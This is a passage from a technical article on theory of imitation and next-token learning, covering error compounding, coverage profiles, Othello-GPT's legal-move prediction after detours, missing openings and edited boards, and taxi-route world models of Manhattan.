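The theorem assumes that the class contains the expert's policy and that training finds the maximum-likelihood model. At test time, the model must also start from the same distribution of prompts as in training and generate sequences of the same length. The class must not become more complex as T grows. Sharing parameters across positions, as a transformer does, can satisfy this condition. If each position had its own function, ln|Π| would grow in proportion to T.

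Matching the expert in the recordings may also be the wrong goal. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert whose actions are sometimes replaced by noise, and a learner that must do as well as the expert would without the noise. If noise replaces 10% of actions, only about one in 38,000 recordings of 100 steps contains no noise. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of recordings the learner needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. A learner that can query the same noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches needs only polynomially many rounds.

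They also trained models to add 31 numbers modulo 7. When 20% of the expert's actions were noisy, the interactive method did far better than behaviour cloning, but with a noise-free expert the two were about equal. This kind of noise matters less for predicting legal moves, since a bad move in a recorded game is usually still legal.

### Misspecified next-token prediction

Log loss no longer has a horizon-free guarantee when the model class does not contain the expert's policy. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the best model in the class has a D² of d, but next-token training on sequences of T tokens produces a model whose D² is of order dT, up to a constant limit. If d is 0.001 and sequences have 100 tokens, the trained model's D² can be of order 0.1, and more data does not remove this gap.

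For plain log loss, they also prove an upper bound on the amplification factor that is proportional to T · ln W. The bound assumes that no model in the class gives any token less than 1/W of its true probability. Without a condition like this, a model that gives a possible token zero probability can make the loss infinite, and the amplification factor has no finite limit.

A different training objective could in principle avoid the growth. Rohatgi and colleagues show that an estimator that compares candidate models on whole sequences keeps the factor constant, but it takes too much computation to use in practice. They also prove that for any method that fits a sequence one token at a time, there is some problem where the factor is of order T. In that problem, each position has its own function and the best model's squared distance is only 2⁻ᵀ, so it is unclear how well the result applies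 to a transformer with shared weights and a larger misfit.

How fast error grows also depends on how it is measured. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the whole sequence, which is the model's expected excess log loss. By this measure, the trained model's error is at most a constant multiple of the best model's, plus a term for limited data that grows in proportion to T. Xu and colleagues call the growth under Hellinger distance an artefact of the metric. But the KL divergence of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' divergences, so the best model's error usually grows with length, and so does any constant multiple of it. For example, an error of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 100 tokens.

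Neither measure is an illegal-move rate. A model that plays a different opening from the training players can be far from them by both measures without making an illegal move.

### The coverage profile

*The Coverage Principle* asks whether a trained model gives enough probability to the responses in its training data. For a prompt x and a complete response y, its coverage profile is

Cov_N = Pr[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ],

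where π is the data distribution, π̂ is the model, and the probability is over prompts and responses drawn from the data. A lower value is better. If Cov₁₀ is 0.02, then 2% of the data consists of responses to which the model gives a tenth or less of their true probability.

The coverage profile matters when a system samples many responses and keeps the best, a method called Best-of-N. Suppose each response is either right or wrong and a checker can identify the right ones. If Cov₁₀ is at most one half, then with 93 samples the system's success rate is at most Cov₁₀ + 0.01 below that of the data distribution. Log loss can be a poor predictor of Best-of-N performance. If a response has probability 0.001 and is missing from 500 training examples, a maximum-likelihood model may give it zero probability. The model's KL divergence is then infinite, but the response adds only 0.001 to the coverage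 profile.

For well-specified classes, the rate at which next-token training improves the profile does not explicitly depend on sequence length. The paper tests the idea on transformers that find paths through layered graphs. The prompt lists the edges, the start and the target, and the response lists the nodes on a path.

In one experiment, each graph had four valid paths, and the training data used one of two rules to choose among them. One rule applied to 90% of graphs and the opposite rule to the other 10%. Telling which rule applied was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning. KL divergence kept falling throughout fine-tuning, but the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened. For large N, the coverage profile predicted whether any of N sampled paths was correct better than KL divergence did.

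A simplified calculation shows how KL divergence can fall while Cov₄ rises. Suppose a model has learned both rules but cannot determine which one applies. If it gives each rule's path a probability of 0.5, its KL divergence is 0.69 and its Cov₄ is zero. If it instead gives the common rule's path 0.9 and the rare rule's path 0.1, its KL divergence falls to 0.33. But the correct path now gets only a tenth of its true probability on the rarer graphs, so Cov₄ rises to 0.1.

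A second experiment used graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. In 5% of the graphs, half the layers required a choice that the model could not learn to make, so it had to guess. KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, since each extra guess added to the loss. The coverage profile did not grow, because it counts a badly predicted response once, however many guesses the response contains.

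This kind of coverage differs from concentrability, which concerns whether the data reach the target states. A model could give the right chess moves almost no probability even if its training data contained every position in the test. It could also match its training data perfectly when those data included none of the test positions. The theorems in *The Coverage Principle* assume the same distribution of prompts in training and afterwards, and relaxing that assumption requires a separate coefficient for the shift.

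### Forced detours and longer sequences

A forced detour replaces the model's chosen token with a different legal one. If an experimenter does this with probability 1% at each of 100 steps, 63% of sequences contain at least one detour, however accurate the model is. The horizon-free theorem does not apply to these sequences, because it covers only sequences the model generates by itself. The quadratic bound doesn't help either, because its error rate is measured on states the expert reaches.

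The recovery bound suggests that a model should cope better with detours if its training data include the states that follow them, with correct continuations, and if it predicts the same moves from a given state however it got there. Adding sequences with random legal deviations should therefore help more than adding the same number of ordinary expert sequences. Running DAgger on the model's own choices may not be enough, because a detour can lead to states that neither the model nor the expert would reach on its own. The experimenter would also have to force detours while collecting the labels.

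The horizon-free theorem applies to learners trained on sequences as long as those they must generate, so it does not guarantee that a model trained on 100-token sequences can generate 200-token ones. The training data contain no histories longer than 100 tokens, so even a model that is perfect up to step 100 could, in the worst case, make an error at every one of the next 100 steps. State coverage may still be good, since a long drive can return to familiar intersections, but this helps only if the model treats a familiar state at step 150 as it did at step 50.

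Accumulated mistakes and sequence lengths missing from training should produce different error patterns. If the model has a constant 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, the share of sequences with at least one mistake rises smoothly from 9.5% by step 100 to 18% by step 200. A sudden rise just after the longest training length would suggest that the model's predictions depend on position as well as on the state. An experimenter can check this by giving the model correct histories of each length, so that it faces unfamiliar lengths without its own earlier mistakes in the input.

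## Othello: tournament games against random games

Othello seems to be the strongest evidence for coverage theory. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Othello-GPT on tournament games between expert players and another on games of random legal moves. The tournament model soon makes illegal moves when a game becomes unusual, while the random-game model almost never does.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes. Discs never leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

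### The two models

Li and colleagues collected 140,526 tournament games from two websites and used 80% of them, about 112,400, for training. The random training set has 20 million games. They tested each model on held-out games of the same kind as its training games, checking at each move whether its top prediction was legal. The tournament model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the random-game model's 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

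Nonlinear probes on the best layer of each network got 9.4% of squares wrong in the tournament model and 1.7% in the random-game model. The gap matters more than these small percentages suggest, because the hard part is telling the colour of the discs. Each move is recorded as the square it fills, so a probe can easily tell which squares are occupied. About half the squares are occupied on average, so if all the errors concern colour, the probe gets about a fifth of the discs wrong in the tournament model and about one in 28 in the random-game model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes a similar correction by comparing probes with a floor, the share of the board one could predict if no disc ever changed colour.

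The tournament model therefore tracks the board, though not well. Li and colleagues also edited the represented state of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the random-game model, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Those squares usually mattered in the tournament model too, but so did many others, as expected for a model that predicts strategic choices. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) suggests that the tournament model is probably memorising statistics of its training sequences. The probes and edits suggest instead that the model combines a partial representation of the board with cues about what experts play.

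### Compression, distinction and detours

Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the same two trained models. The random-game model scored 0.98 on compression, 1.00 on distinction recall, and 0.99 on distinction precision. The tournament model scored 0.00, 0.27, and 0.65.

They also had each model generate games while replacing some of its moves with randomly chosen legal ones. When they replaced 10% of moves, 97% of the random-game model's games were legal throughout, but only 5% of the tournament model's were. Without replacements, both models produced only legal games. That result may come from very few distinct games, since a model that always plays its most probable move will produce the same game from the same opening.

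### How poor coverage could produce these results

Suppose a position has ten legal moves, and tournament players almost always choose one of three. The coverage account then runs as follows:

1. A random detour has a 70% chance of being one of the seven moves that experts avoid.
2. The history after such a move almost never occurs in tournament games, so its density ratio is very large or infinite.
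3. The state is usually unfamiliar too. The new disc stays on the board, and the discs it turned over affect which moves are legal later. A different move order can sometimes lead back to a familiar position, but a random detour makes this unlikely.
4. The training loss hardly depends on what the model predicts in these positions, so low training error guarantees nothing about them.
5. In random games, all ten moves are equally likely, so the positions that follow a detour are ordinary training positions.

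Vafa explains in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) that random players make the bad moves that champions would not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a model recovers the world's structure "to the extent that its data force it to". Its example of success is a model trained on "sufficient random Othello games", which implies that both the number of games and their randomness matter. Outside board games, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) similarly identifies a lack of varied behaviour in expert-only data as a significant source of errors in models that predict how an environment will respond to actions.

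This account relies on the idea of coverage, but the bound adds little support for it. Suppose every position has eight legal moves and 10% of the model's moves are replaced at random. The model's preferred move then has a probability of about 0.91 in the test games, compared with 0.125 in random training games, so each move multiplies the density ratio of the history by up to 7.3. After five moves the ratio can exceed 20,000, while the bound becomes uninformative at 10,000 for a training error of 0.01%. The random-game model thus stays accurate for dozens of moves beyond the point where the history bound is informative. Measuring coverage over board states helps early in the game, when many move orders lead to the same board, but most later positions are also very rare in random play.

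The random-game model must therefore generalise from games that only partly resemble the test games. One plausible reason it can do this is that legality depends on short lines of discs, and random games contain a wide variety of these lines even if they never contain the same whole board. Random games would then cover the test games' features rather than their histories or states. The next section examines Li and colleagues' experiment with a missing opening move, which tests how far such generalisation goes.

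### Errors without any shift

Poor coverage in the theory's sense cannot explain the tournament model's 5.17% error rate. Li and colleagues split the tournament games at random, so the training and held-out games come from the same distribution and the density ratio is 1 everywhere. The errors must come from the limited number of games, the network or the training procedure.

An error rate this high could also explain much of the collapse under detours. Suppose the model makes no mistakes until the first detour, and after that each move it chooses has an independent 5.17% chance of being illegal. Replacement moves are always legal. The table compares the share of 60-move games that would be legal throughout under these assumptions with the share Vafa and colleagues observed.

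| Moves replaced at random | Tournament model, observed | Tournament model, if 5.17% of its later moves are illegal | Random-game model, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 25% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.99 |

With 1% of moves replaced, the ordinary error rate is enough to explain the result. With 10% replaced, an error rate of about 7%, not far above the ordinary rate, would produce the observed 0.05. The gap is clearest with 50% replaced. Half the moves are then guaranteed to be legal, so more games should be legal throughout, but almost none are. Matching that result requires an error rate of roughly 15%, three times the ordinary one. This estimate is rough because it assumes independent errors and rests on about one legal game in a hundred.

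The detour results therefore combine two effects. A model that often makes illegal moves in ordinary expert games will rarely complete a legal game once it leaves its preferred line, and unfamiliar positions seem to raise its error rate further. Coverage could explain only this increase. The well-known contrast of 0.05 against 0.97 makes the increase look much larger than it is, because a small chance of error on each move compounds over a whole game.

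Coverage theory would also predict that detours do more damage when they use the moves experts avoid most. Vafa and colleagues tried such detours by substituting the model's lowest-ranked legal move instead of a random one. The share of legal games was 0.70 with 1% of moves replaced and 0.01 with 10% replaced, compared with 0.66 and 0.05 for random detours. Given the standard errors, these differences are too small to support the prediction or count against it.

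Even the random-game model makes some mistakes without a distribution shift. *How High Is 0.6?* re-tested it on 1,000 random games and found 34 illegal predictions among 58,992, or 0.06%. The error rate was 1.3% after a pass. Passes are uncommon in the data, but they also make the task harder, because the list of moves doesn't mark them and the model has to work out that a player had no legal move. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability this model assigns to illegal moves tends to rise during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. They used ordinary games, so a distribution shift cannot explain the rise.

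### Legal moves that experts do not play

The 1% threshold for allowed moves also weakens the compression and distinction scores as evidence about coverage, because it could make even a perfect predictor of tournament games do badly on both tests.

Suppose experts play a certain legal move 1.2% of the time after one move order and 0.8% of the time after another that leads to the same board. A perfect predictor would allow the move after the first order but not the second, and so fail the compression test. A perfect predictor of random games would always pass. A position has at most 60 legal moves, so if all are equally likely, each has a probability of at least 1/60, or about 1.67%.

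The scoring makes such failures very likely. In Othello, the 30 sampled continuations run to the end of the game. If each has 50 moves, the model must score all 1,500 moves above the threshold when given the other history. A model that passes each check 99% of the time, independently, would almost never pass all of them. The tournament model's score of 0.00 shows that it treats equivalent histories inconsistently somewhere, but does not measure how inconsistent it is.

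Distinction recall has a similar problem. Many of the true separating continuations contain moves that no expert would make, because Vafa and colleagues took them from random legal play. If the tournament model gives such a move less than 1% probability after both histories, it misses the difference between the two boards, even if it represents both correctly.

The boards in these tests also came from simulated random games. For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues used boards that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. Most of these are probably early positions, since random games quickly diverge. The test boards therefore matched the training distribution of the random-game model but not that of the tournament model.

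Expert preferences cannot explain every failure. A perfect predictor of tournament games would never give an illegal move the highest probability after a history that occurs in those games, so the 5.17% error rate means the model has learned the training distribution imperfectly. After moves that no expert would allow, however, the tournament distribution does not define a correct prediction, so a model could predict expert games perfectly and still predict anything there. This part of the coverage account still holds, but it explains only why failure is possible.

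### More games or more variety

The random set contains about 178 times as many training games as the tournament set. The tournament games provide at most 6.7 million moves to fit Othello-GPT's 25.3 million parameters, while the random games provide about 1.2 billion. Any difference between the two models could therefore come from the amount of data, its variety or both.

Readers of Li and colleagues' work argued about this early on. The forum post *Large language models learn to represent the world* first suggested that the network was too small to learn both legality and good strategy. Its author later withdrew that explanation and attributed most of the difference to the number of games. In the discussion, another reader had proposed that the tournament model learned the wrong rules because some legal moves are so rare in expert play. The post's author thought this unlikely and noted that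 expert games are less diverse in two separate ways, since they visit fewer positions and show fewer of the legal moves in each one. A third participant pointed out that a model can learn the rules perfectly and still make illegal moves if it represents the board incorrectly. The probe errors give this some support, since a model that represents many discs as the wrong colour will misidentify which lines it can trap. None of the participants ran an experiment to decide between these explanations.

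Yuan and Søgaard trained their seven language models, which differ in architecture, on both kinds of games, with training sets of different sizes. The models predicted the next move well when trained on many games, and they learned similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the tournament model failed because of something peculiar to Othello-GPT's architecture, and it fits the view that the size of the training set matters.

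It does not rule out variety as an explanation, because a larger sample of games also contains more positions and more of the legal moves in each. Next-move accuracy is also a poor guide to behaviour after a detour, as the tournament model shows. In some cases the models matched moves to the right squares with up to 99% accuracy, but this is easier than working out which discs are on those squares.

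### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The simplest experiment is to train Othello-GPT on 112,400 random games, with the same number of training steps as the tournament model. If the new model fails about as often as the tournament model after detours, the size of the dataset explains most of the original difference. If it does nearly as well as the model trained on 20 million games, the variety of the games explains most of it. Balogh and Jelasity have compared equal-sized datasets in chess, with 500,000 games of each kind.

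Experimenters should test each model on both kinds of games. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) does half of this for chess by taking models trained on human games and testing them on random legal games. Every move token in the random games also appears in the training data, so unfamiliar tokens cannot explain the lower performance. The Othello experiment should also report how often the model's top move is illegal at each step, separately for steps before and after the first detour. That would avoid relying on the 1% threshold and show directly how much the error rate rises in unfamiliar positions.

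Variety can also be increased gradually. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) does this for models that learn from an agent's recorded experience. It varies the number of recorded steps from 10 to 2,560 and, separately, the share of exploratory actions from 0% to 100%. In a similar Othello experiment, a strong program could play a fixed number of games, replacing a chosen share of its moves with random legal ones. If coverage is the cause, failures after detours should become less frequent as that share rises.

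A further experiment would separate the effect of missing positions from that of missing moves. The model would be trained on the original tournament games, but at each step it would learn to predict a randomly chosen legal move instead of the one the expert played. It would see only positions that experts reach, but would learn all the legal moves in each. If this model still predicted legal moves after detours, the tournament model's weakness would come mainly from seeing only the moves experts chose. If it predicted legal moves in held-out expert games but failed after detours, the missing positions would be the cause, as the coverage account requires.

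## Othello: missing openings and impossible boards

Othello-GPT also predicts legal moves well in games where a coverage bound over histories guarantees nothing. An Othello game has four possible first moves: C5, D6, E3 and F4, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. Li and colleagues trained a new copy of the network on 20 million random games, none of which started with C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new model's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the model trained on all four openings.

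Li and colleagues say that the model had seen none of the test sequences, which suggests that every test game started with C5. If the test set mixed all four openings and the error rate stayed at 0.01% for the other three, the rate for C5 games would be about 0.05%, which is still very low.

No training game opens with C5, so every history in a C5 game has an infinite density ratio. Counting every uncovered input as an error doesn't help, because all of these histories are uncovered. The resulting upper limit on the error rate is 100%, which is 5,000 times the observed rate.

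### Other routes to the same board

Li and colleagues point out in a footnote that different move orders can lead to the same board, so the training games may contain some of the test boards. For example, C5, C6, D6 produces the same position as D6, C6, C5, but only the first sequence is missing from the training data.

This cannot happen in the first two moves. If D6, E3 and F4 are all empty, the game must have started with C5, so the model's first two predictions in a C5 game are always for boards that are missing from training. With 59 predictions in a 60-move game, an error rate of 0.02% amounts to about 0.012 errors per game. Even if all the errors fell on those two predictions, the model would get each of them wrong only about 0.6% of the time on average. The first is easy to get right by accident, though, because White's legal replies to C5 are the same as those to D6 (C4, C6 and E6).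 A model that confused the two openings would still predict a legal move.

Later in the game, other openings can lead to the same board, but Li and colleagues don't report how many test boards can be reached this way. A board that another opening can reach has a finite density ratio, though it may still be very large. Random games diverge so quickly that few midgame boards in the test set are likely to appear anywhere in 20 million training games.

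Equivalent routes can make a model look better at generalising than it is. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the result of applying several functions to a string, such as sorting it and then keeping only the vowels. Accuracy on new sequences of the same functions was 70% when every test sequence gave the same results as some training sequence on at least some inputs, and 4% when none did. The matching control in Othello would be to score the model only on boards that no other opening can reach.

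The board's symmetry is another way to restore coverage. At the start, the two black discs lie on one diagonal and the two white discs on the other. Reflecting the board in either diagonal, or turning it by 180 degrees, leaves this position unchanged and moves C5 to E3, D6 or F4. Every C5 game is therefore a reflection or rotation of equally likely games with the other openings. If symmetric boards count as the same state, the density ratio is 1, and the model should make no more errors on C5 games than on its training distribution.

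That guarantee holds only for a model that treats mirror images alike. Othello-GPT receives each move as one of 60 unrelated symbols and has to learn from the games which squares are neighbours. It might have learned the symmetry too, but many of the rules researchers have found inside it apply only to particular squares.

### Editing the board into impossible positions

Li and colleagues' second test removes state coverage altogether. They edited the model's internal board in 2,000 cases. Half of the edits produced positions that legal play can reach, and half produced positions that it cannot. For example, the disc on C5 must be black after the opening C5, so a board with a white disc there is impossible. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test on other cases with a simpler method, and also erased discs. The table gives the average number of moves wrongly included or omitted per case. The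 baseline compares the unedited model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

| Edit | Baseline | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

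The edits work about as well on impossible boards as on possible ones. No training game contains an impossible board, so its density ratio over states is infinite, and no history leads to it. An explanation of the model's success must therefore rely on parts of the board rather than the whole board.

These impossible boards are only mildly unusual. Each edit changes one of the 64 squares and alters the set of legal moves by only about two squares on average. Results on these boards therefore don't show that the model would handle a board filled at random.

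The edits also test only how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in one layer, the next layer sometimes restored its original colour, so they repeated the edit in every later layer. Repeating the edit bypasses the step in which the model works out the board from the moves, whereas the missing opening tests both steps together.

### Reusable squares and lines

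The smaller parts might be the states of individual squares. Nanda and colleagues found that the model represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", with a separate direction in the activations for each state. Linear probes for these states are 91% accurate after the first layer and 99.6% accurate near the end of the network. A board is then approximately a sum of 64 familiar vectors, one per square. Flipping a disc replaces one of these vectors with another familiar one, so even an impossible board contains no new single-square states.

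Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found the same code in new models trained on Othello and on variants with different rules. When one model learned two games, probes trained on the first game could edit the model's representation of the second game's board almost as well as probes trained on the second.

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) calls this kind of coverage compositional support, meaning that every component of the test distribution also occurs in training, even if the combinations are new. Support alone doesn't guarantee success, since a model may learn each combination separately. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) prove a guarantee for functions that are sums of one function per component. The frequencies of the individual components must be similar in training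 and test, and the components must vary independently enough in training, but their combinations may change much more.

A small case shows why this works. Suppose that two squares can each be in state 0 or 1, and that three of the four combinations occur equally often in training. For a sum of two functions, the value at the missing combination is

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0).

The error at (1, 1) combines the three training errors in the same way, so its square is at most nine times their mean square. The density ratio is infinite, but the class-relative coefficient is 9.

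Legality, however, depends on combinations of squares rather than a sum over them. A line makes a move legal only if it has both an opponent's disc next to the empty square and one of the player's own discs beyond it. If state 1 means that a square meets its condition, the correct value is 0 for each of the three combinations seen in training and 1 for the missing one, where a sum would predict 0. Li and colleagues describe a rule that requires every condition along a line to hold, and a move is legal if at least one of the eight lines from its square qualifies.

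Whole lines are therefore better candidates for the reusable parts. A line pattern consists of an empty square, a direction and the number of discs to trap. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and the training set contains about 1.2 billion positions. Even if each position contained only one pattern, the average pattern would appear more than a million times. Removing the C5 opening or flipping one disc changes which patterns occur together but probably introduces no new ones.

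### A bag of heuristics

Researchers who reverse-engineered the random-game model in 2024 found neurons that detect these patterns. They treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector and compared its activity with the patterns on 60,000 boards. They found that 610 neurons each matched, almost perfectly, a group of patterns that all made the same move legal. Near-perfect detectors in three of the later layers covered 75% of all the patterns. Switching off such neurons in the second half of the network, excluding the last layer, lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percentage points on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised the matching move's probability by 15 points, so the neurons there seem to suppress the move.

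Other neurons help work out the board. One implements a rule that is roughly as follows: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who moved. The rule does not apply to the same shape elsewhere on the board, and it can be wrong because it checks that B4 and C4 contain discs but not that A4 has trapped them. When it fires by mistake, other rules have to outweigh it, and the correct colours appear only in later layers.

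The researchers' best guess was that the model consists of many such rules, a "bag of heuristics", although they couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. The distinction isn't entirely clear. An eight-layer network can't replay 60 moves one after another, so it has to do much of the work in parallel, and even an exact algorithm would look like a long list of local checks if it performed them all at once.

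Local rules can work on boards outside the training data because each one depends on only a small part of the board. A detector for one line responds the same way whether the other squares come from a C5 game, a D6 game or an impossible position.

The same rules can fail when several of them conflict. Suppose that a mistaken rule adds 1 to the score for the wrong colour and a correcting rule subtracts 1.5. The correction outweighs one mistake, but two mistakes at once exceed it by 0.5. Each rule may have fired thousands of times in training, but the two mistakes never occurred together, so coverage of individual rules doesn't predict the failure. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for robots trained on small datasets. Seeing every component was not enough for success on new tasks, and the number of component pairs seen together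 helped to explain which tasks succeeded.

Passes may be a natural example of rules failing in Othello. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to every other move, which picks out one player's moves when the players alternate. An unmarked pass breaks the alternation, so these heads pick out the wrong player's moves unless another part of the network corrects the error. This could help explain why the model's illegal-move rate rises to 1.3% after a pass, though nobody has traced those errors to these heads.

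The model also doesn't use the same rules throughout a game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. When few squares are empty, the model may be able to rely on simpler cues, such as whether an empty square is surrounded. Editing the model's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

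### Can feature coverage predict success in advance?

So far, researchers have found line patterns in a trained network and then used them to explain results that were already known. A theory of feature coverage would have to specify the features before the test.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage using only the training data. Two fragments count as equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the result in the training examples and at least k pairs of examples show this. An input is covered if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example. This definition predicted results well in synthetic tasks where a transformer had to combine two randomly generated lookup tables. The transformer's accuracy rose with the number of examples supporting the necessary swaps, and stayed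 at chance, about 2%, on uncovered inputs.

This definition gives the wrong prediction for the missing opening. A chain from a C5 game to a training game must replace the first move. No training game opens with C5, so no pair of examples can support the swap, and every C5 game is outside coverage. Yet Othello-GPT predicts these games almost perfectly. Pruthi and colleagues measured coverage by how often each function appears in each place in the sequence, and found that accuracy fell as these frequencies shifted. By the same measure, the shift in the Othello experiment is infinite.

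Both measures treat C5 played first as separate from C5 played third. Chang and colleagues state that a model can go beyond their coverage by reusing one operation in several places. Othello-GPT's training games include Black playing C5 on later moves, so if the model processes the move in much the same way wherever it occurs, a C5 opening is not entirely new to it. Random lookup tables don't allow this reuse. Whether the opening is covered therefore depends on what the network reuses as well as on the games in the dataset.

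*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) makes this dependence exact. It gives a computer-checked proof that a model that fits its training data will handle new combinations if its computation follows the same steps as the task and each intermediate result has exactly one internal code on the training data. The theorem also assumes that every input to every step has appeared in training. An impossible board violates this assumption if "find the legal moves on this board" is a single step, because the whole board is then a new input. If each step checks only one line, all the inputs may have appeared in training, and the theorem can still apply. Finding out which description fits the network requires looking inside it.

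A model may not use a feature even when its training data covers that feature well. Chawla and colleagues trained one model on equal numbers of ordinary Othello games and games of a variant in which trapped discs disappear. Some move lists are legal in both games, but practically all such lists longer than about 12 moves come from ordinary Othello. On these shared lists, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with only 67%, although the same probes worked well on typical variant games. The model could represent the variant's board but mostly didn't on these lists. Pushing its activations towards the variant in an early layer raised accuracy on the variant's board to 77%. The model's behavior is reasonable under next-token training, which gives almost no reward for tracking a board that is almost never the right one.

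Experimenters could test the role of line patterns by training a new model on games that leave one pattern out. For example, they could remove every game in which a capture along the top row from A1 to A5 makes a move legal. A model that learns a separate detector for each line should then miss that capture, even on otherwise ordinary boards. If the model instead learns a general rule for lines, or the symmetry of the board, it should still find the move, because the training games would contain the same capture in other places.

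## Manhattan taxi routes: a correct map and failed routes

A model that fails after a detour may have learned the wrong map, or it may have learned the right one and lost track of its position. Taxi routes can help distinguish these explanations. Vafa and colleagues concluded in 2024 that even their best model was very far from recovering Manhattan's street map, but researchers who examined that model's internals in 2026 found an accurate map.

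### Three ways to build a route

Vafa and colleagues began with taxi records from early 2014 that give only each ride's start and end points. They matched these points to a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, where each street is a one-way link between neighbouring intersections. Usually only two of the eight compass directions are legal at an intersection. Each training sequence lists an origin, a destination, one direction per street and an end token.

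The routes themselves are artificial, and Vafa and colleagues built them in three ways:

- Shortest paths connect the two ends of each recorded ride by the shortest route. This gives 2.9 million routes, or 120 million tokens.
- Noisy shortest paths do the same after adding random delays to every street, with 50 different sets of delays. This gives 31 million routes, or 1.7 billion tokens.
- Random walks start at a random intersection and take between 3 and 100 random legal turns. Wherever the walk ends becomes the destination. This gives 91 million routes, or 4.7 billion tokens.

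The state consists of the current intersection and the destination, because the end token is legal only at the destination. There are about 21 million states. The test rides use origin–destination pairs that never occur in training, so from the second token on, no test history appears in the training data. But Vafa and colleagues split the pairs at random, so the test pairs are typical of the training pairs.

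The shortest-path model has 12 layers and 89 million parameters, while the other two each have 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives their scores on the next-token, probe, compression and distinction tests. Its last five rows show the share of rides that stay on real streets and reach their destination when random legal turns replace some of the model's choices. Vafa and colleagues allowed a detour only if the car could still reach its destination within the 100-move limit.

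| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe for current intersection | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides, no detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid rides, 1% detours | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
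| Valid rides, 10% detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides, 50% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Valid rides, 75% detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

Without detours, all three models look excellent, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points. The random-walk model handles far more detours than the others, but it also fails often when detours are frequent enough. When Vafa and colleagues forced the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, 93% of its rides were valid with 50% detours and 51% with 75% detours.

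### What the ordering says about coverage

The shortest-path model almost never makes a mistake on an undisturbed ride, so its ordinary error rate can't explain its failures after detours. In Othello, the tournament model's ordinary error rate explained much of its collapse. An average route in the shortest-path model's training data has about 38 moves. If each move has a 1% chance of becoming a detour, about 32% of rides of that length contain at least one. The share of invalid rides rose from 1% to 31%, so nearly every ride with a detour seems to have failed.

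Coverage over histories explains this well. A route with a wrong turn is no longer the shortest path from its origin, so shortest-path training data almost never contain its history. In random walks, every legal turn is equally likely, so a detour looks like any other move.

Coverage over states explains the failures less well. The shortest-path data contain about 110 million moves, or roughly five for each possible state and 24,000 for each intersection. The moves are unevenly spread, but after one wrong turn the car will often be at an intersection that appears in thousands of training routes. The legal turns there don't depend on how the car arrived. A model that compressed histories into states could use what it had learned from those routes, but the shortest-path model apparently did not.

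Coverage theory also correctly predicts only the top of the ranking. The noisy routes use more streets and more combinations of turns than the shortest paths, so the noisy-path model should handle detours better than the shortest-path model. It did worse: at 1% detours, 52% of its rides were valid, compared with 69% for the shortest-path model. Its rides are longer and so contain more detours, which may explain part of the gap, but the table gives no evidence that the extra variety helped.

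Differences in training set size weaken the comparison further. The random-walk set has 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-path set and nearly three times as many as the noisy set, so its advantage could come from quantity as well as variety. The shortest-path model is also much smaller than the other two.

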